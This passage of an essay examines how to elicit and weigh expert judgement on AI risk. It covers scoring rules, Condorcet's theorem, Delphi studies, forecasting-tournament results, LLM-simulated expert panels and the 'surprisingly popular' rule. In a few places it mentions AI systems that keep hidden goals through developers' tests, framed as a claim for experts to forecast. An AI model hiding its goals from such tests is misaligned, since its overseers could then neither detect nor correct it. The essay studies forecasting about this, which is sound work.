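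| Answer | Score if 40% say yes | Score if 10% say yes | Expected score for a believer | Expected score for a disbeliever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.42 | −0.83 | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| No | −0.20 | +0.16 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

Each person expects to do best by telling the truth, even though the organisers never learn whether the claim is true.

The proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Alignment experts may not fit this assumption, since the 22-person project suggested that sceptics and concerned participants weigh the same arguments differently. For example, a sceptic who thinks her field is full of alarmists won't take her own doubt as evidence that doubt is common.

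The rule also assumes that people don't collude. Suppose 80 researchers answer honestly, eight of whom believe the claim, while 20 colluders all say yes and predict that only 1% of respondents will say yes. The colluders' false predictions make "yes" look surprisingly common. If the two scores count equally, each colluder gets +0.12, and each honest researcher who doesn't believe the claim gets −0.12.

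Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, asks each researcher for only one answer. The organisers use that answer to forecast what a randomly chosen colleague will say, then score the forecast against the colleague's actual answer. In the example, "yes" implies a 34% chance that the colleague also says yes, and "no" implies 22%. With a logarithmic score, a researcher whose honest answer is "yes" expects −0.64 for saying so and −0.68 for saying "no". But the organisers have to know everyone's starting beliefs to calculate the 34% and 22%. If all the researchers agree to say "no" whatever they think, each gets −0.25, which is better than any of them could expect if everyone answered honestly.

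Both rules work by changing how much a person can earn from an answer. They may not deter someone who hopes that an alarming or reassuring figure will change a law and is willing to lose money for it.

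## Does agreement among experts indicate truth?

Most structured methods produce at least some agreement, so anyone who uses the results has to decide how much that agreement is worth.

### Why a majority can beat its members

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting agreement in 1785. Suppose *n* people, an odd number, vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has the same probability *p* of being right. If their votes are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

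the sum, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. If *p* is 60%, a majority of nine people is right 73% of the time and a majority of 99 is right 98% of the time. But if *p* is 40%, those figures fall to 27% and 2%. Adding voters makes a group more reliable only if its members do better than chance.

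Condorcet's premises also imply a rule for how much to trust a vote. If *p* is 60%, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 1.5. Someone who starts at even odds and sees nine experts split eight to one should move to odds of 1.5⁷, or about 17 to one, in favour of the majority's answer. A panel of 99 that splits 53 to 46 has the same margin of seven votes, so it is equally strong evidence, even though its experts are almost evenly divided.

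The average of several numerical estimates can also be more accurate than the people who made them, but only when some estimates are too high and others too low.

These arguments hold only if the question has a definite answer, the experts answer honestly and do better than chance on it, and their errors don't all lean in the same direction. Each condition is easy to check for a weather forecast, but nobody knows whether alignment experts do better than chance on the test-case claim.

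### When experts share evidence and get no feedback

Experts who read the same research can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the evidence on a question is misleading one time in five. Each expert has a 70% chance of answering correctly when the evidence is sound and a 30% chance when it is misleading, so each is right 62% of the time. A majority of nine is then right 74% of the time, but a majority of 99 is right only 80% of the time, and no larger panel can do better. Even after a unanimous vote, the odds that the answer is correct would be only four to one. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved a general version of this result in 2004. Correlated errors similarly limit the accuracy of an average of experts' estimates.

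People also need feedback to become reliable. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, jointly concluded in 2009 that intuitive judgement deserves trust only when the environment is regular and the expert has had enough practice with feedback to learn its patterns. Experts on superhuman AI have had no such practice. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as having slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

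In their paper on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that the lack of feedback affected the forecasts. Participants who were strongly concerned about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones. This fits the idea that people seek evidence for their views when there is little danger of an embarrassing result. It also fits a sincere belief that the danger will come from systems much more capable than those of the next few years.

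The best evidence on long-range forecasting comes from geopolitics. In 2023, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on topics where specialists had no short-run advantage. Expertise can therefore be useful decades ahead, but only on some subjects, and those subjects were slow-moving and had a long historical record.

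### The accuracy records of Delphi and its rivals

Most tests of structured methods use questions whose answers the researchers already know or will soon learn. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi panels with the averaged answers of people who responded once, without interacting. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it outperformed other structured procedures.

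If Delphi were no better than averaging, chance would produce a result as lopsided as 12 to two only about once in 80 times. The advantage over discussion groups is much less certain, because chance would produce a result as lopsided as five to one more than one time in five. Counting wins also ignores how large they were. Rowe and Wright warned that laboratory Delphis differ a lot from the original method, for instance in how expert the panellists are and what feedback they get. They thought the studies might therefore understate what a well-run Delphi can do.

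In 2011, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong compared four methods. They assigned 227 people to face-to-face meetings, Delphi panels, prediction markets or nominal groups, in which people write down estimates, discuss them and then estimate again privately. Eleven groups used each method to answer ten factual questions with percentages. Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than meetings on two questions and about as accurate on the other eight, while prediction markets were less accurate than meetings on three and more accurate on none. Delphi was also more accurate than a simple average of the participants' earlier estimates, while nominal groups and markets improved little on such an average.

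Graefe and Armstrong chose a task on which no participant had special information. This makes the comparison fair but may understate how much discussion can help when people know different things. The participants preferred talking in person, so panellists' satisfaction is a poor guide to their accuracy.

Tests of the IDEA protocol, in which experts discuss their first estimates before privately revising them, have also been encouraging. In a 2018 study by Victoria Hemming and colleagues, 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 future events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones, and discussion and revision improved both. In a validation study reported by Hannah Fraser and colleagues in 2023, groups using a version of the protocol were right 84% of the time about whether social science findings would replicate.

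These studies support collecting several private estimates, exchanging reasons and averaging the revised answers. This seems to improve modestly on a plain average. None of the studies tests a panel on an unprecedented event decades away, and participants could often draw on experience of similar cases.

### Scoring the 2022 tournament

AI forecasts now have a short track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by September 2025. These questions covered AI progress, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The table shows the average probability each group gave to each of four AI results that later happened.

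| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both also overestimated progress in green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. On these questions, both groups erred in the same direction, so their agreement did not indicate that they were right.

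Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, which is good evidence for averaging. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median did slightly better than the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

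The institute also checked whether the people who were most accurate in the short run gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. If the calculation included all 169 participants, even a fairly weak correlation of 0.2 would probably have been visible. However, a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes correlations toward zero.

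Given this result, sceptics can't dismiss high estimates of AI risk as the work of poor forecasters, and concerned experts can't claim they have been proved right because AI progressed faster than expected. Only four of the scored results in the table concern AI capabilities, and unexpectedly rapid progress in language models could explain all four. The next batch of questions will resolve in 2030.

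### A Millennium Prize problem ahead of schedule

Events have already made a more recent forecast by LEAP's experts out of date. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Murphy and colleagues asked the panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, another. The median expert said 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and a quarter said 81% or more.

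AI did so within about a year of the forecasts' publication. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best known of the seven problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

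The LEAP question may still resolve as "no" for 2027, and possibly for 2030, because it depends on reports from the Clay Institute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP report, who had read the Clay Institute's rules. A solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The prize for the one problem solved earlier came seven years after publication.

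The institute has kept to its rules. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that computer verification alone does not satisfy those rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof. If meeting them takes as long as last time, a forecaster who said 20% for 2030 will score better than one who said 80%, even though AI proved the result in 2026. The question requires only "credible reports" from the institute that a solution exists, so the organisers might count an earlier statement.

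This makes the panel's 20% hard to interpret. Some experts may have doubted that AI would be able to solve such problems by 2030, and others may have doubted that the Clay Institute would act in time. Mayland thought the fine print might explain why other panellists gave lower numbers than he did. If most experts were forecasting the mathematics, they badly underestimated it, but one event can't show that 20% was unreasonable. The result is still evidence for the higher forecasts. A quarter of the panel gave 10% or less for 2030 and a quarter gave 50% or more, so if they are scored on the mathematics, the odds that the second group had the better model rise by a factor of at least five.

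The 17 forecasters in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) expected a similar wait. Their median date was December 2035 for an AI working independently to produce a solution that is published in a peer-reviewed journal. This condition is stricter, and neither 2026 proof clearly meets it yet.

### How the panel changed its mind in 2026

LEAP's experts have underestimated progress on other measures too. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so its score overstates how much AI as a whole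 had improved.

Experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected that the best model at the end of the year would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

The same survey found that panellists had raised their expectations slightly. They rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who had also answered the first survey nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

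Its median date for AGI, 2050, is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (80% × 50%). By 2065, the date by which experts were 75% confident on the same assumption, it is about 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. These forecasts also predate the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs.

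Repeated errors in the same direction are a good reason to expect AI sooner than the panel's median, but a weaker reason to change one's view of alignment. LEAP's median probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Using those medians, someone who raises the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75% should double their overall estimate of catastrophe from 4% to 8%. But the test-case claim is conditional on a highly capable AI, so its probability should hardly change.

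### What can be tested when nobody can see the answer

Many quantities in risk models cannot be observed, such as the chance that an attacker with a certain AI system would succeed against a certain defence. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) propose testing estimates of these quantities indirectly, by checking whether the estimator passes tests that any reliable estimator should pass. They did this for Delphi panels in which language models played five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and another model summarised the answers between rounds.

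One test is how accurate the panel is on similar questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz hid the success rate of one AI agent on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. They repeated this for every agent on two benchmarks and for every combination of agent and task type on a third. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, the average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents.

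The panels judged their own uncertainty less well. The ranges that the AI panellists considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Forecasts about AI that outperforms human researchers require this kind of extrapolation, so good results on present systems may be weak evidence that such forecasts are accurate.

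A reliable estimator should also respond to evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true values was −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. Restoring the names and descriptions raised it to 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the improvement came from naming the agents, so the panels seem to have relied on the models' prior knowledge of those agents. Passing this test shows that evidence moves the estimates in the right direction, but when the true value is hidden, it cannot show that they move by the right amount.

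The third test is agreement with human experts, and its weakness is that the experts disagree with each other. In a 2025 study by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, two human panels estimated how much AI would help someone create malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel was within 5 points of one human panel, so it was at least 11.6 points from the other, and nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth.

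Agreement was also worst where it would be most useful. Lorenz and Fritz used two AI panels to repeat a 2019 survey of specialists on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, under high warming, both panels gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the specialists' median of 120. For 2300, the panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

AI panels sometimes disagreed with humans for a simple reason that the experimenters could fix. In a question about ransomware, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. Most AI panellists started from the product of these figures, $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid by victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, the GPT-5.1 panel's answers were within 6% of the human median. Bringing back a human panel to check a misunderstanding like this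 is much harder.

These experiments also show that agreement within a panel can mean little. Personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task before the summary and by only 0.5 afterwards. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. Anyone who saw only one model's final answers would think the experts had reached a consensus, even though most of the uncertainty came from the choice of model. Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models.

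A human panel on alignment could take the same three tests. Experts could predict how often a hidden goal in a present-day model would survive developers' tests, revise their predictions after seeing new results, and compare them with a second panel's. An expert who failed all three would deserve less trust on the test-case claim, but one who passed would still have to explain why a much more capable system should behave similarly.

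### When expert judgement is the answer key

Some tests of AI use expert agreement as the standard of truth. TASTE, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton released in August 2026, compares a model's choice of the better of two AI safety proposals with the experts' choice. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

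With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about five points, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. People matched the labels only about three quarters of the time, so the labels are partly a matter of individual judgement, and some are probably wrong.

When a label is wrong, a model loses marks for the right answer. Suppose 80% of the labels are correct, and a model's errors are unrelated to the experts'. A model that always identifies the better proposal would score 80%, and one that is right two thirds of the time would score 60%. A model that learned to share the experts' mistakes could score 100% while being right only 80% of the time. A high score on TASTE would therefore show that a model can imitate experts' taste in research, which could be useful for sorting proposals, but not that its taste is better than theirs.

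Researchers could check experts' judgments more reliably by carrying out both proposals in each pair and seeing which produced more useful results. However, this would be slow and expensive, and experts would still have to judge what counts as useful.

### Agreement about values

For value questions, such as how much risk to accept for faster medical progress, it is less clear what a correct answer would be. If there are moral facts, and people recognise them better than chance, Condorcet's theorem applies to these questions too. But without known correct answers, nobody can check whether people do better than chance, and people from similar backgrounds may share moral blind spots. If there are no moral facts, agreement can still show what a group wants or what it would accept as fair.

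On either view, people can make mistakes about values, for instance by contradicting themselves. Someone who would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe for a certain benefit but reject a 0.5% risk for the same benefit has made a mistake, whatever her values are. A panel can help its members find such contradictions without deciding whose values are right.

John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer suggested a different aim, meta-consensus, in their 2006 article *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*. Meta-consensus means agreeing on what is at issue without agreeing on the answer. People can accept that their opponents' values are legitimate, that their opponents' factual beliefs are credible, or that a certain set of options is the right one to choose from. In a dispute about pausing AI development, the two sides could choose different options even if both accept that preventing catastrophe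 and curing disease are important, that nobody can yet rule out hidden plans in AI systems, and that the options are a ban, a slowdown and no new limits.

Agreement about the options can prevent a problem with majority voting that Condorcet also discovered. Suppose three experts rank the policies as follows:

- The first prefers a ban, then a slowdown, then no limits.
- The second prefers a slowdown, then no limits, then a ban.
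- The third prefers no limits, then a ban, then a slowdown.

Three experts might rank AI policies in ways that leave the majority without a consistent preference. The first prefers a ban, then a slowdown, then no limits. The second prefers a slowdown, then no limits, then a ban. The third prefers no limits, then a ban, then a slowdown. By two votes to one, a ban beats a slowdown, a slowdown beats no limits, and no limits beats a ban. If all three come to place the policies on a scale from strict to lax and rank them by distance from their favourite, the third expert will move a slowdown to second place, and a slowdown will beat both alternatives. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean reported in 2013 that deliberative polls moved participants' rankings closer to this kind of shared order, although agreement on the policies themselves did not generally increase.

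Meta-consensus is useful for mapping expert disagreement because organisers can check whether it exists without knowing who is right. But it can still leave out something important. For example, if a panel drawn mostly from AI companies and safety organisations agrees on three options, people outside those circles may want a fourth.

### Looking for truth held by a minority

A majority can be wrong when only a few people know a decisive fact. In 2017 Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule for finding such cases. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer, as in Prelec's earlier method for rewarding honesty. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group had predicted.

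The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to say yes. The group therefore predicts fewer "no" answers than it gets, and the rule, which selects the answer that is more popular than predicted, correctly selects "no". Across tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

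In the earlier example of a vote on the strong version of the test-case claim, researchers who believed the claim predicted a "yes" share of 34%, and the others predicted 22%. Suppose everyone agrees that 40% of the field would vote "yes" if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. If the claim is true, 60% vote "no" and the majority is wrong. But the actual "yes" share of 40% exceeds the average prediction of 0.4 × 34% + 0.6 × 22% = 26.8%, so the rule correctly selects "yes". If the claim is false, the actual share of 10% is below the average prediction of 23.2%, so the rule selects "no".

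The rule works here because everyone agrees on how the truth would affect the votes. Alignment experts may not agree on this, and there is evidence that some misjudge their colleagues. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk in the 2022 tournament overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. If the believers in the example predicted a "yes" share of 70% instead of 34%, the average prediction would rise to 41.2%. The actual share of 40% would then be lower than predicted, so the rule would select "no" even though the claim is true. The organisers would notice that the believers had misjudged the field, since 70% is far from 40%, but they could not tell from the votes alone which answer was right.
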